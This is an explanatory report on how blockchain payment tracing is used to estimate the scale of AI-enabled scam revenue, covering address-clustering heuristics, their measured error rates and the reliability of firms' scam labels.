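# Measuring the Scale of AI-Enabled Fraud Through On-Chain Payment Tracing

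## How a scam payment appears on a public ledger

On-chain payment tracing means following cryptocurrency through blockchains, the public ledgers on which most cryptocurrency payments appear. Police use it to pursue stolen money, and cryptocurrency companies use it to screen customers. Researchers have used it since at least 2014 to estimate how much criminals earn. Scammers now collect much of their money in cryptocurrency, so an analyst who knows which payments went to scammers can add them up to estimate the size of the whole trade. Since 2025 some analysts have also tried to identify the part that involves AI.

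Published figures for scam losses in 2025 vary widely. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee that scams worldwide took in at least $14 billion of cryptocurrency that year, according to the tracing firm Chainalysis. TRM Labs, a competing firm, put the total at about $35 billion in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies internet-crime complaints from the public, reports $893 million in losses from complaints that involved AI. Estimating the harm AI does through fraud means starting from figures like these and knowing what each one includes.

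### What a blockchain records

A blockchain is a list of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add new transactions in batches called blocks. Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes. Changing an old entry is impractical, and anyone can download the whole list. Each entry shows the sender, receiver and amount, and its block shows the time.

The sender and receiver are identified by addresses, which are strings of characters that work a little like account numbers, except that no bank issues them. One person can hold any number of addresses, and creating a new one is free. Anyone who has an address's private key, a secret number, can spend the funds held there.

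A public ledger does not show the names of the parties or the purpose of a payment, so a $3,000 transfer to a scammer looks like a $3,000 transfer to a cousin. Chainalysis has the same problem with older kinds of crime, such as drug dealing, where the buyer happens to pay in cryptocurrency. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, it calls such payments "virtually indistinguishable from licit transactions in on-chain data" and generally leaves them out of its totals. Money that moves only between bank accounts does not appear on the ledger at all. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, of which $11.4 billion involved cryptocurrency. The other $9.5 billion left no on-chain record for a blockchain analyst to trace.

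Blockchains record funds in two ways, and the difference matters for tracing. Bitcoin records outputs, which are amounts of bitcoin that each belong to one address, instead of account balances. A payment consumes earlier outputs whole and creates new ones. Suppose a victim holds one output of 0.3 bitcoin and another of 0.5 and wants to send 0.6 to a scammer. The transaction consumes both and creates an output of 0.6 for the scammer and one of just under 0.2 that returns to the victim as change, often at a fresh address. The small remainder is the fee. An outsider can see both new outputs, but the ledger doesn't label which is the payment and which is the change. One party probably controls both input addresses, because spending them together required both keys. Most methods of grouping Bitcoin addresses rely on this inference.

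Ethereum and Tron work more like a bank. Each address has a balance, and an ordinary payment lowers one balance and raises another. Such a payment has a single sender and no change, so it is easier to read, but it has no joint inputs to suggest which addresses share an owner.

Scam money has moved heavily towards ledgers of this second type, because scammers prefer stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar. A stablecoin on Ethereum or Tron is a program that keeps its own table of who holds how many coins. In TRM Labs' data, stablecoins made up about 84% of verified payments into fraud schemes in 2025, up from about 70% the year before. Victims don't have to worry about exchange rates, and the coins are easy to sell. The drawback for scammers is that the company behind a stablecoin can often freeze the coins at a given address.

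Analysts also have to read more than one ledger. TRM Labs' total for illicit payments covers five: Bitcoin, Ethereum, Tron, Binance Smart Chain and Polygon. When money moves from one ledger to another, the analyst has to find it again on the second.

### From a bank account to cash

Romance baiting, which many sources call "pig butchering", is a scam in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. It is a useful example because it involves nearly every kind of record. The invented victim here is a retired teacher in Ohio who loses $60,000, close to the FBI's average of $62,604 for complaints involving cryptocurrency.

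| Step | On the public ledger? | Who else holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls with the scammer | No | Dating and messaging platforms |
| Teacher moves savings to an exchange | No | The bank and the exchange |
| Teacher buys stablecoins at the exchange | Usually no | The exchange |
| Teacher sends the coins to a scam address | Yes, with the exchange as sender | The exchange |
| Scammer moves them to a consolidation address | Yes | Usually nobody outside the scam |
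| Scammer passes them to a launderer | Yes | The launderer, perhaps a marketplace |
| Launderer pays out cash or bank money | No | Banks or casinos, in part |

The scam begins with a text, an advertisement or a match on a dating app. The scammer soon moves the conversation to a messaging platform and later brings up an investment. The victim then has to find the money, still before any payment reaches the blockchain. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) describes an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, which found that victims tend to empty checking and savings accounts, sell investments and draw on retirement funds, then borrow against the house or on credit cards. Banks and similar institutions reported about $6.4 billion in suspected scam-related activity of this sort.

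Next the teacher opens an account at an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency. Exchanges usually keep customers' coins at their own addresses and track who owns what in a private database, so buying $60,000 of stablecoins changes that database but not the ledger. The first public entry appears when the teacher withdraws the coins to the "deposit address" shown on the fake investment site. It records a payment from the exchange to the scam address without naming the teacher, and only the exchange can identify the customer who requested the withdrawal. Some victims instead put cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk. The FBI received 13,460 complaints about kiosks for 2025, with $389 million in losses, about two thirds of it from people over 60.

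The teacher probably sends the money in several payments. Chainalysis puts the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, far below the average loss that victims report to the FBI. The two averages come from different populations, but the gap fits the FBI's description of how these scams run. The fake site shows profits to encourage larger deposits, and when the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers ask for "taxes" and "fees". The profits never appear on the ledger, where the payments for taxes and fees look like more investment.

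The money goes from the scam address to a consolidation address, where the scammers pool payments from many victims. In a case that Chainalysis describes in a chapter republished by Asia Times, scammers in the Tai Chang compound, on the border of Myanmar and Thailand, ran a site called tickmilleas that impersonated a financial firm. Victims paid through US exchanges, and the operators then moved the money quickly through several wallets and consolidation addresses. According to TRM Labs, many fraud networks now move funds on within 48 hours, whereas they once let stablecoins sit for long periods. They often swap the stablecoins for coins that are harder to freeze, then change back into stablecoins shortly before cashing out.

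A launderer then takes the coins and pays the scammer in another form, minus a fee. Chinese-language networks do much of this business. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that these networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025 through nearly 1,800 active wallets. Some of the networks advertise on guarantee marketplaces, mostly on Telegram, which hold payments in escrow between scammers and their suppliers. TRM Labs lists brokers, networks of money mules (people who lend their bank accounts) and casinos as the places where the coins become spendable money.

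Once a launderer takes the coins, they keep moving on the ledger but belong to somebody else, so an analyst who keeps following them is soon looking at the launderer's other customers. Scam proceeds can also return to the ledger as newly mined coins. US prosecutors charged the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with directing forced-labour scam compounds. TRM Labs thinks it likely that the group converted victims' money into ordinary currency and spent some of it on bitcoin-mining machines. Newly mined bitcoin has no payment history, so an analyst cannot link it to a victim from the ledger alone.

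### Where AI comes in

Scammers use AI before the money moves. The FBI describes scammers using it to make fake profiles, cloned voices and videos of celebrities endorsing an investment, and to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Language models also let them write to victims in languages they don't speak, and face-swapping software lets a worker in a compound appear on a video call as the person in the profile pictures. The teacher might have encountered all of these, but the transfer from the exchange to the scam address would look the same on the ledger if a person had typed every message and no call had taken place.

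AI can leave a trace on a ledger through scammers' own purchases. Much of this buying happens on guarantee marketplaces, which Burns Koven describes as one-stop shops whose merchants offer tools for altering faces, lists of potential victims, social media accounts and AI software. Two of them, Huione and Xinbi, dominated the trade for several years. A buyer pays the marketplace, usually in stablecoins, and the marketplace releases the money once the vendor delivers. If both payments take place on a blockchain, an analyst who knows the addresses can see that a scam bought something from an AI vendor. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels instead, and those purchases don't appear on the ledger.

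### Who does the tracing

Two American companies, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, produce most of the totals that newspapers and governments quote, and both earn their revenue from the same data. The Chainalysis website, which carries the *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), advertises software for tracing funds, screening addresses and preventing fraud, and claims more than 1,500 customers. Burns Koven recommended in her testimony that the government make more use of technology against scams, and her employer sells such technology. TRM Labs sells forensic tools, compliance tools and bulk data. It also operates Chainabuse, a site where victims report scam addresses, and some of its $35 billion total comes from such reports.

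Both companies benefit when the problem looks large and tracing looks powerful. The lists of addresses behind their totals are part of the product, so outsiders can't easily check them. The commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, since investigators act on these firms' data and a firm whose labels kept failing would presumably lose customers.

Academics work more openly and on a smaller scale. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) surveyed twelve earlier estimates of what criminals earned in bitcoin, from ransomware to fake giveaways, and found that eight had released their starting addresses. The researchers also built and published a tool that reproduces the different methods. Their survey covers only Bitcoin, though, so the best-documented methods come from a ledger that scammers use less and less, and most scam money now travels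 in stablecoins.

### The recipe

All twelve studies follow variations of the same four-step procedure, which is also the simplest way to think about the firms' totals.

1. Collect seed addresses, meaning addresses known from outside evidence to have received scam payments. The teacher's complaint would supply one. Others come from scam websites and emails, social media, security firms' reports, or malicious software that researchers run in isolation to see which address it displays. The yield can be poor. One study of sextortion emails extracted 12,533 payment addresses, and only 2% had ever received anything. For the typical criminal group in the data that Gomez and colleagues assembled, there was a single seed.

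2. Expand the set by looking for other addresses under the same control. Say the analyst finds forty more that empty into the same consolidation address as the teacher's, and that these forty took in $2 million. The estimate for this scam has gone from $60,000 to $2.06 million on the strength of one inference. Three of the twelve studies skip this step and count only what the seeds received.

3. Filter out what doesn't belong. The consolidation address received the same $2.06 million a second time, so an analyst who added up every receipt would report $4.12 million. Some studies also drop payments of the wrong size or from before the scam began. The most dangerous mistake involves exchanges. If a seed turns out to be an address that an exchange runs for one of its customers, expanding it can pull in thousands or even millions of addresses that belong to the exchange's other customers, who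 have nothing to do with the scam.

4. Add up the remaining deposits and convert them to dollars. With stablecoins this is trivial. With bitcoin the date matters: a scam that took one bitcoin when the price was $20,000 looks five times as lucrative to someone who converts at $100,000. Nine of the twelve studies used the rate on the day of payment, which is closest to what the victim gave up.

The total also needs its own date, because both the ledger and the list of known scam addresses keep growing. Only two of the twelve studies gave the exact block at which they stopped counting. Chainalysis expects its $14 billion figure for 2025 to pass $17 billion as it identifies more scams, even though the payments are already on the ledger.

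## Grouping addresses that belong to one operator

The total in the teacher's case rose from $60,000 to $2.06 million because an analyst inferred that forty other addresses belonged to the same scammers. Analysts call such a set of addresses a cluster. They build clusters by applying rules of thumb, or heuristics, to patterns on the ledger, and each rule assumes something about how people or their software behave. When the assumption is wrong, the rule may miss addresses and make the estimate too low, or include other people's addresses and make it too high, which can inflate it thousands of times over.

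Clusters group addresses by control, which isn't the same as ownership. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) defined the controller of an address as the party one would expect to take part in its transactions. An exchange that stores its customers' coins controls the addresses, but the customers own the money. Patterns on a ledger are mostly evidence of control, while a scam total depends on who owns the money.

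### Addresses that spend together

The most widely used rule for Bitcoin is the multi-input or co-spend rule. If a transaction spends from two or more addresses, analysts infer that one party controls them all, because the sender needed every key. They apply the rule transitively, so if one transaction spends from addresses A and B and another spends from B and C, they group all three.

Suppose address A has received 1 bitcoin, B has received 2 and C has received 4. One transaction spends from A and B, and a later one spends from B and C. No transaction spends from both A and C, but B connects them, so all three go into one cluster. An analyst who starts from A alone counts 1 bitcoin without clustering and 7 with it. If victims of the scam sent all of that money, 7 is the right total. If the scammer also runs a separate Ponzi scheme through C, the cluster is still correct, but 7 is too high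 for the scam under study. Gomez and colleagues give this as a reason to treat a cluster's total as its owner's income, which may come from several campaigns.

The rule works better than one might expect, given that people could use a new address every time. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, attribute this to a few habits, chiefly that people reuse addresses and unnecessarily merge coins from different addresses. Each reuse gives the analyst another chance to link that address to others.

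The share of an operator's addresses that the rule finds is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely have the true list to check against. In 2015, Jonas Nick used a flaw in a lightweight Bitcoin program to obtain the addresses in 37,585 wallets. The multi-input rule alone could link, on average, about 69% of the addresses in a wallet, but these wallets belonged to ordinary users who had no particular reason to hide.

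*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, which used lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged two companies, and it recovered 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company, although one large company accounts for much of that result. The rule did worse when the researchers looked at whole clusters, including addresses that nobody had reported. Precision, roughly the share of a cluster that belongs there, fell to 0.36, and recall, the share of the true set that the cluster captures, was 0.44. For some companies the rule failed almost completely. Precision may be somewhat better than 0.36 if the companies' lists were incomplete, since an unreported address presumably counts against the rule.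 Still, the results vary so much with the choice of measure that they are a poor basis for assuming that any particular cluster is right.

### Exchange wallets and CoinJoins

Suppose C is a deposit address that an exchange created for one of its customers. The exchange holds the key to C, so it must have signed the transaction that spent from B and C. B is therefore an exchange address too, and by the same reasoning so is A. The seed is then the scammer's deposit address at the exchange, while B and C may be the deposit addresses of two customers with no connection to the scam.

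The rule correctly groups the three addresses, since the exchange controls them all. But exchanges routinely sweep many customers' deposits together, so the cluster grows beyond these addresses and their 7 bitcoins to include every customer whose deposits the exchange ever swept alongside them, and all of that money counts as scam revenue. The correct total is the 1 bitcoin that arrived at A.

In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) collected Bitcoin addresses from a help forum for victims of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Of the 197 addresses that had received money, 75 were not grouped with any others, 102 were in fairly small clusters averaging 58 addresses, and 20 were in clusters averaging 2.9 million. According to Chainalysis's labels, all of these largest clusters belonged to exchanges, wallet services, darknet markets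 or mixers (services that pool many people's coins to hide where they came from). An analyst who included the whole cluster for each of the 197 addresses without checking would have counted these services' customers as extortionists.

A CoinJoin breaks the rule in a different way. Several people who want privacy build one transaction together, and each signs only for their own coins, so nobody has to reveal a key. If the transaction that spent from B and C was a CoinJoin, B and C have different owners. The right cluster is then A and B, with a total of 3 bitcoins. The rule would wrongly add C, along with every other address that C's owner has spent from alongside C.

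Analysts try to detect CoinJoins from their shape and leave them out. Kappos and colleagues tested the detector in BlockSci, a popular open-source analysis program, on 120 clusters, half of which contained at least one CoinJoin that Chainalysis had identified. The detector wrongly accepted 12 of those 60 clusters. Their own classifier, which looks at patterns across the whole cluster, wrongly accepted 6, but it also rejected 7 good clusters where BlockSci rejected 3. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters can lead to false convictions as well as missed ones. The error in a revenue estimate depends on who else took part in the CoinJoin, and a single participant with a large business could account for most of the total.

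### Following the change

The multi-input rule misses any address that its owner never spends from together with another address. The change-address rule is meant to recover some of these. If an analyst can identify which output of a payment is the change, that output's address joins the sender's cluster, along with any addresses already linked to it.

The classic way to identify the change output is to look for a new address. Wallet software tends to create a new address for change, while a payee may have used theirs many times. If exactly one output goes to an address that has never appeared on the ledger, the analyst takes it to be the change. Meiklejohn and colleagues left a transaction unlabelled if more than one output went to a new address, if the transaction created new coins, or if the sender returned change to an address they were spending from.

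In the earlier example, a victim combined outputs of 0.3 and 0.5 bitcoin to pay 0.6 to a scammer. Many scam sites could show each victim a fresh address. If this one does, and the victim's wallet sends the change to a third address that it has used before, the rule wrongly treats the 0.6 as the change and puts the scammer's address in the victim's cluster.

Repeated payments of this sort form a peel chain. Someone starts with a large output, pays out a small part of it, sends the rest to a change address, and repeats this from the new address until little remains. Large services do this automatically. Each step may spend from only one address, in which case the multi-input rule can't link the addresses and the analyst has to identify the change at every step. If the analyst mistakes the payment for the change, they start following the payee's money, and every later transaction they trace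 in the chain belongs to someone else.

Meiklejohn and colleagues found that even a low estimated error rate in identifying change addresses can leave unrelated operators grouped together. They estimated errors by checking whether a supposed one-time change address received money again later, and at first 13% did. Many of these were false alarms from a gambling site that paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. Excluding them cut the rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address cut it to 0.17%. The method still produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that included the exchange Mt. Gox, a payment company and the drug market Silk Road, among others. The team had to add more exclusions and remove some links by hand.

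Because links between addresses are transitive, each wrong link merges two entire clusters, so a few mistakes between big clusters can do more harm than thousands between small ones. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) assembled 35 million transactions where later spending had revealed which output was the change, and trained a machine-learning model that combined 26 clues. At a false-positive rate of 0.06%, the model identified the change in 82% of cases, compared with about 39% for a simple vote among the clues.

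The researchers then set an even stricter threshold, equivalent to a false positive rate of 0.044%, and ran the model over about 300 million transactions where the change output was unknown. If that rate held, the model would create about 130,000 wrong links. The run produced a single cluster of 224 million addresses, which merged 113 of the 273 services whose identity the researchers knew.

Adding a constraint made the method usable. The program did not merge two clusters if the model was confident that one had paid the other. After that, only seven known mergers remained, though relaxing the false-positive rate to 1% raised the number to 60 even with the constraint. Careful clustering produced a modest gain, increasing the measured flow of bitcoin from darknet markets to exchanges by 13.8%.

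Kappos and colleagues compared several change rules by using each to extend 60 clusters that Chainalysis had verified, usually by asking the service concerned. They counted an added transaction as an error if Chainalysis had labelled it as someone else's. For four published rules, the average error rate ranged from 12.7% to 64.2%, with the 2013 Meiklejohn rule at 51.6%. Their own method, which uses consistent habits such as where a service's software places the change in a transaction, had an error rate of 0.02%.

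The 51.6% is compatible with the earlier 0.17%, because Meiklejohn and colleagues checked for only one visible symptom of error, and a payee who used a fresh address only once would have passed. Bitcoin habits had also changed since 2013. The 0.02% warrants some caution too, because unlabelled transactions counted as correct and Kappos and colleagues tested services, whose automated payments are unusually regular. They acknowledge that anyone who deliberately varied their transactions could defeat the method.

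### Fifteen methods on the same seeds

These errors are easier to judge in dollars. Gomez and colleagues ran 15 estimation methods on CryptoLocker, a ransomware group whose income five earlier studies had estimated at between $310,000 and $1.1 million. They fixed the end date for counting and used two sets of seed addresses from the earlier studies, one with two addresses and one with those two plus two more.

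| Method | Two seeds | Four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what the seeds received | $12,532 | $11.4 million |
| Add the seeds' multi-input clusters | $528,046 | $26.4 billion |
| Add clusters, except for seeds in exchange or similar clusters | $528,046 | $12.0 million |
| As above, counting only payments of the right size and date | $309,935 | $313,330 |
| Add change-address clusters to the multi-input ones | No result after five days | No result after five days |

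Clustering works as intended with two seeds. The seeds had received very little, and the rule added 966 addresses and raised the total about 42-fold. With four seeds, the same rule gives a total of $26.4 billion. One of the extra seeds was a customer's address at an exchange called btc-e, and the other was in a huge cluster that had formed around an address with a blank private key, which anybody could use. Because the same coins passed through the exchange repeatedly, the method counted 134 million bitcoins of deposits, though the system will never create more than 21 million.

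Excluding the two bad clusters still leaves $12 million, most of which went directly to the extra seeds. Gomez and colleagues suspect that those two addresses were unrelated to CryptoLocker, but they couldn't prove it. The two columns agree only after the analyst discards payments of the wrong size or date. This filter works because ransomware often demands set amounts. Romance-baiting victims send whatever they can raise, so analysts of those scams can't use it.

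The change-address methods did not finish because the seeds' cluster had reached 160 million addresses. Three of the earlier CryptoLocker studies reported using a change rule, yet their totals were close to those from multi-input clustering alone. Gomez and colleagues suggest that those studies may not have applied the rule transitively.

They also assembled 30,424 payment addresses from public datasets on six types of crime, of which 8,816 had received anything by April 2023. Fewer than 1% of these turned out to be wallets at exchanges or similar services. A public database of labels caught most of them but missed nine, and those nine were enough to wreck three of the six totals:

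- Giveaway scams, which promise to double any cryptocurrency sent to them, came to $6.1 billion. With the missed wallets handled properly the figure was $12.2 million, about 500 times lower.
- Fake-exchange scams came to $231 million instead of $1.0 million.
- Ransomware came to $543 million instead of $115.5 million.

A machine-learning classifier found the missing exchanges. A billion-dollar total for giveaway scams is so implausible that a careful researcher would look for the mistake. The ransomware figure is the most worrying of the three errors because it is five times too high but doesn't look obviously wrong.

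The change rule did even worse. The researchers knew which of 141 criminal groups was responsible for 8,021 of the seeds. Adding the change rule produced one cluster of 543 million addresses that contained seeds from 91 of those groups, as well as exchanges, gambling sites and mixers. The researchers advise leaving change addresses out of revenue estimates, though they thought the newer method from Kappos and colleagues was worth trying.

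Larger clusters also contain more transfers between their own addresses. Dropping those internal transfers cut the combined total for the six crimes from about 172,000 bitcoins to 41,000.

### Groups that clustering can't expand

For 40% of the 141 groups, multi-input clustering found no further addresses. These groups always withdrew money from one payment address at a time, so there was no joint spending to observe. Three quarters of all 141 groups did this for at least half of their withdrawals. Gomez and colleagues think criminals probably know about the rule and avoid it.

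That is plausible, but the same pattern can arise by accident. Someone who collects everything at a single address has no second address to spend from, and a wallet that holds one large output doesn't need to combine it with another. The rule also can't group addresses whose money hasn't moved yet, as with the DeadBolt ransomware group. Whatever the reason, the estimate for these groups is the amount their known addresses received.

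Researchers have worked around this problem for particular groups. Gomez and colleagues describe a 2018 ransomware study in which Danny Huang and colleagues made tiny payments to criminals' addresses. The amounts were too small to spend on their own, so a criminal who wanted them had to spend them together with other coins. For one group that spent from single addresses, Huang's team followed the money one step further, to the addresses where it collected, and applied the multi-input rule there.

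Another option is to start from the payer. Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, noticed that two clusters had sent many known ransoms and probably belonged to a negotiator, a firm that handles ransom payments for victims. They traced the clusters' other payments and found another 465 likely ransom addresses, which had received $401 million. They needed extra tests to separate ransoms from other business, because the larger cluster had handled nearly two million bitcoins and was probably part of a trading desk. Romance baiting has no obvious equivalent to the negotiator, since its victims pay individually through ordinary exchanges.

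### Stablecoins on Ethereum and Tron

All of the error rates so far come from Bitcoin, but most scam payments now arrive in stablecoins. The multi-input and change-address rules don't apply to ordinary stablecoin transfers on Ethereum or Tron, so analysts need other evidence to group those addresses.

The main replacement is deposit-address reuse, which links wallets that send coins to the same exchange deposit address. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to one of its main addresses. If wallet X sends 5,000 coins to address D, and D forwards them to a known main address of an exchange twenty minutes later, D looks like a deposit address. If wallet Y also sends coins to D the following week, X and Y probably belong to the same customer.

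*Tutela* (2022), an open-source privacy tool for Ethereum, automatically identifies exchange deposit addresses using a list of exchanges' main addresses and two thresholds: the largest allowed difference between the amount received and the amount forwarded, and the longest allowed delay. If the thresholds are too tight, it misses deposits that the exchange forwards late or in batches. If they are too loose, it can mistake an ordinary person who passes money on to an exchange for a deposit address, and then group everyone who ever paid that person as a single customer.

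The rule depends on customers being the only people who pay into their deposit addresses. If a scammer gives victims an exchange deposit address to pay into, the rule would group the victims with each other and perhaps with the scammer. If a launderer has several scams pay into one account, the rule would group those scams together. For tracing a scam's proceeds, the rule is most reliable near the end of the trail, where the scammer is moving their own money to an exchange.

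The rule should also work on Tron, because it needs only exchanges that forward deposits, and Tron has plenty of exchange traffic. *Decoding TRON* (2025) counts 1.75 billion transfers there of USDT, the largest stablecoin, and finds that most of its top 50 holders on Tron are exchanges. In Merkle Science's *Transforming Blockchain Security*, one analytics firm describes watching Binance forward deposits in this way and calls the technique effective on Ethereum-type ledgers, but gives no error rate.

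Fee payments can also link addresses. An address that holds only stablecoins usually can't move them until someone sends it a little of the ledger's own coin to pay the fee, and the sender may be the operator. *No Place to Hide* (2026) uses this clue on Tron to group trading bots, which are programs that profit by trading just before and after other people's orders. It assigns nine of twelve bots to one operator because they shared a funder, had addresses with matching opening characters or divided the markets between them, though no single clue covers all nine. Shared funding can mislead when the funder is an exchange, which sends coins to huge numbers of unrelated people.

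Address reuse can also still link deposits and withdrawals to the same person. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) looks for people who used the mixer on Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain and withdrew to the same address they had deposited from. This method misses anyone careful enough to withdraw to a different address.

Grouping the forty addresses in the teacher's case relies on yet another inference, that addresses sending all their funds to the same place have the same owner.

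| Rule | Assumption | What breaks it | Usable for stablecoins on Tron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-input | One party holds every key in a transaction | CoinJoins; exchanges, if the analyst wants owners | No, since transfers have one sender |
| Change address | The sender's change goes to a new address | Payees who also use new addresses | No, since transfers leave no change |
| Deposit-address reuse | Only the customer pays into a deposit address | Victims or several scams paying into one account | Yes |
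| Common funder | Whoever pays the first fee is the operator | Exchanges and other services that fund strangers | Yes |
| Common destination | Addresses emptying into one place share an owner | A launderer or exchange at the destination | Yes |

If the scammers own the consolidation address, $2.06 million is a fair estimate of what they took. But if it belongs to a launderer, the forty addresses could belong to forty different scams, or in some cases to people who weren't scamming anyone. The ledger looks much the same either way, so the analyst needs outside evidence, such as a seized phone or an exchange's records, to determine who owns the address.

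Academic researchers have mostly avoided this kind of leap. Of the twelve studies that Gomez and colleagues surveyed, those that looked beyond Bitcoin counted only direct payments to known scam addresses on other ledgers, and the survey recommends doing the same until better methods exist. By that standard, the teacher's scam earned $60,000. The commercial firms presumably go further, but it is hard to tell how far. Cable and colleagues note that the industry's ransomware reports don't explain in detail how the firms identify payments.

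## Labelling addresses as a scam, and testing the labels

An analyst who has grouped the forty-one addresses in the teacher's case still has to work out who runs them and whether the people who paid were victims. Analysts call this step attribution, and most of the evidence for it comes from outside the ledger. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) points out that the most useful label for police is usually the name of an exchange, because the exchange can identify its customer. In an estimate of scam revenue, the label determines whether the analyst counts all the money sent to the address.

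A scam label combines a claim that an operator holds the keys to an address with a claim that the operator cheated the people who paid. Deception is easy to establish for a fake-giveaway site, but it can remain unsettled for years when the operator looks like a real business. Chainalysis (2024) added $8.7 billion in creditors' claims against the collapsed exchange FTX to its illicit total for 2022 after FTX's former chief executive was convicted of fraud, although nothing on the ledger had changed. It said it would count similar cases if courts convicted.

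### Where the labels come from

**Victim reports.** The teacher's complaint is good evidence about one address, since the teacher sent money there and couldn't get it back. But the withdrawal record shows both the sending and receiving addresses, and a confused victim may report the sending one, which belongs to the exchange. Miedema (2023) describes address poisoning, in which an attacker sends coins from an address that resembles the target's own, hoping the target will later use it by mistake. A victim could also copy the lookalike address into a complaint.

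A few bad reports can badly distort a total, as a few missed exchange wallets did in the work of Gomez and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 people each report a real scam address that received $50,000, and one more reports an exchange address that received $500 million. More than 99.9% of the reports are correct, but only $50 million of the analyst's $550 million total went to scammers. Analysts therefore have to measure label accuracy in dollars as well as in addresses.

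**Scam websites.** Researchers can also collect addresses from scam sites. Wang (2024) studied the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor, and identified 2,564 illicit sites with 1,189 payment addresses. These addresses had received 90.8 bitcoins, and connections between them pointed to 66 campaigns. Finding an address on a scam page is fairly strong evidence that it belongs to the scam, but if the operator shows each visitor a new address, the researcher collects addresses that no victim will pay. Romance-baiting sites are probably harder to cover, because scammers send the links privately.

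**Test payments.** Some investigators pay the suspect, as Danny Huang's team did with ransomware groups. Merkle Science (2023) uses tiny payments, known as dust, to find related addresses and exchanges' main wallets. This suits Bitcoin, where a tiny output stays distinct until someone spends it. On Tron it merges into the address's balance, so the investigator can see only that the address later paid somebody. Dusting can extend a well-supported label to related addresses, but it can't show whether the owner is cheating anyone.

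**Seized and leaked records** are the best evidence, because operators kept them for their own use. They tend to become available late, and only for operators whom police catch or insiders expose. The analyst also has to check what each address was for. In the Prince Group case, TRM Labs connects a substantial portion of the 127,271 bitcoins that US authorities seized to one of the group's mining companies, so it would be wrong to count those coins as payments from victims.

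**Official lists.** TRM Labs counted 21 crypto-related sanctions designations by the US, UK and EU in 2025, 16 of which included addresses. Sanctions name an organisation, though, and its receipts may come from many sources. Huione, the Cambodian conglomerate behind one of the large guarantee marketplaces, received over $39.6 billion in 2025 by TRM's count. That is more than TRM's total estimate for fraud, and some of it was money other criminals were laundering. Lists also change for legal reasons. The US removed the mixer Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025 after an appeals court decision. Stablecoin companies also freeze addresses, but they may do so over fraud, hacking, sanctions or terrorism, and the freeze alone doesn't show which.

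**Behaviour.** An analyst can also infer a label from an address's pattern of payments, without outside evidence about that address. Chainalysis's Signals data, discussed below, is the main example.

Even with good evidence, analysts have to choose a category. The tracing firm BlockSec, in its *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), counts all inflows to a service with several functions under its main business, and acknowledges that this makes the classification less precise. Chainalysis put $10.8 billion of its $40.9 billion illicit total for 2024 into a catch-all category for organisations that commit crimes such as scams or sell services to those who do. That category presumably includes some scam revenue that is missing from the figure for scams.

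These choices can make a company's record look better than it is. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports in *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats* that Binance used Chainalysis data to claim that only 0.007% of its volume in June 2025 was directly linked to illicit wallets. Binance attributed a figure of 0.016% for the same month to TRM Labs. Both firms then pointed out that Binance's numbers left out some kinds of crime, including hacks.

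The same article describes a dispute over one label. Chainalysis and TRM Labs both attributed an address to Huione after it had moved more than a billion USDT within weeks. Tether, which issues USDT, appeared to doubt the attribution, but both firms stood by it. The agreement between two competitors is somewhat reassuring, but they may have relied on the same evidence, and outsiders can't check. ICIJ also notes that Tether has partnered with both firms, so labelling companies sometimes do business with companies that their labels reflect badly on.

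### Verified fraud and complaints in TRM's $35 billion

TRM Labs estimates that people sent about $35 billion to fraud schemes in 2025. About $23 billion of this is what TRM calls verified fraud, from its own work and from the Beacon Network, a system in which law enforcement agents flag addresses and exchanges receive immediate alerts. The other $12 billion, about a third of the total, comes from community complaints on TRM's Chainabuse site, and TRM describes it as "alleged".

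The $12 billion appears to be the total that reached the reported addresses, which may be much more than the people who complained had lost. Counting all of it is reasonable when an address belongs to a scammer, since most victims never report and their payments ought to count. But it greatly overstates fraud when the address belongs to an exchange or a payment company, as in the $550 million example. TRM presumably screens out the obvious cases, because it knows many exchanges' addresses. The addresses still counted by mistake would be busy ones that nobody has labelled, which also add the most money to the total.

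TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Key Insights* (2026) uses a stricter standard for its estimate of all illicit activity, $158 billion in 2025. TRM counts only hacks and transfers to addresses it has attributed to illicit entities. It leaves out unattributed addresses because they include a large volume of legitimate activity, and it calls the result a floor. Applying the same standard to fraud would leave $23 billion.

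The verified part is also uncertain. An officer who wants to stop a withdrawal has good reason to flag an address before the evidence is complete, and some flags are probably mistaken. Still, the verified figure is the better one to compare with Chainalysis's $14 billion for the same year. Using it cuts the gap between the two firms from $21 billion to $9 billion, so complaints account for more than half of the original gap.

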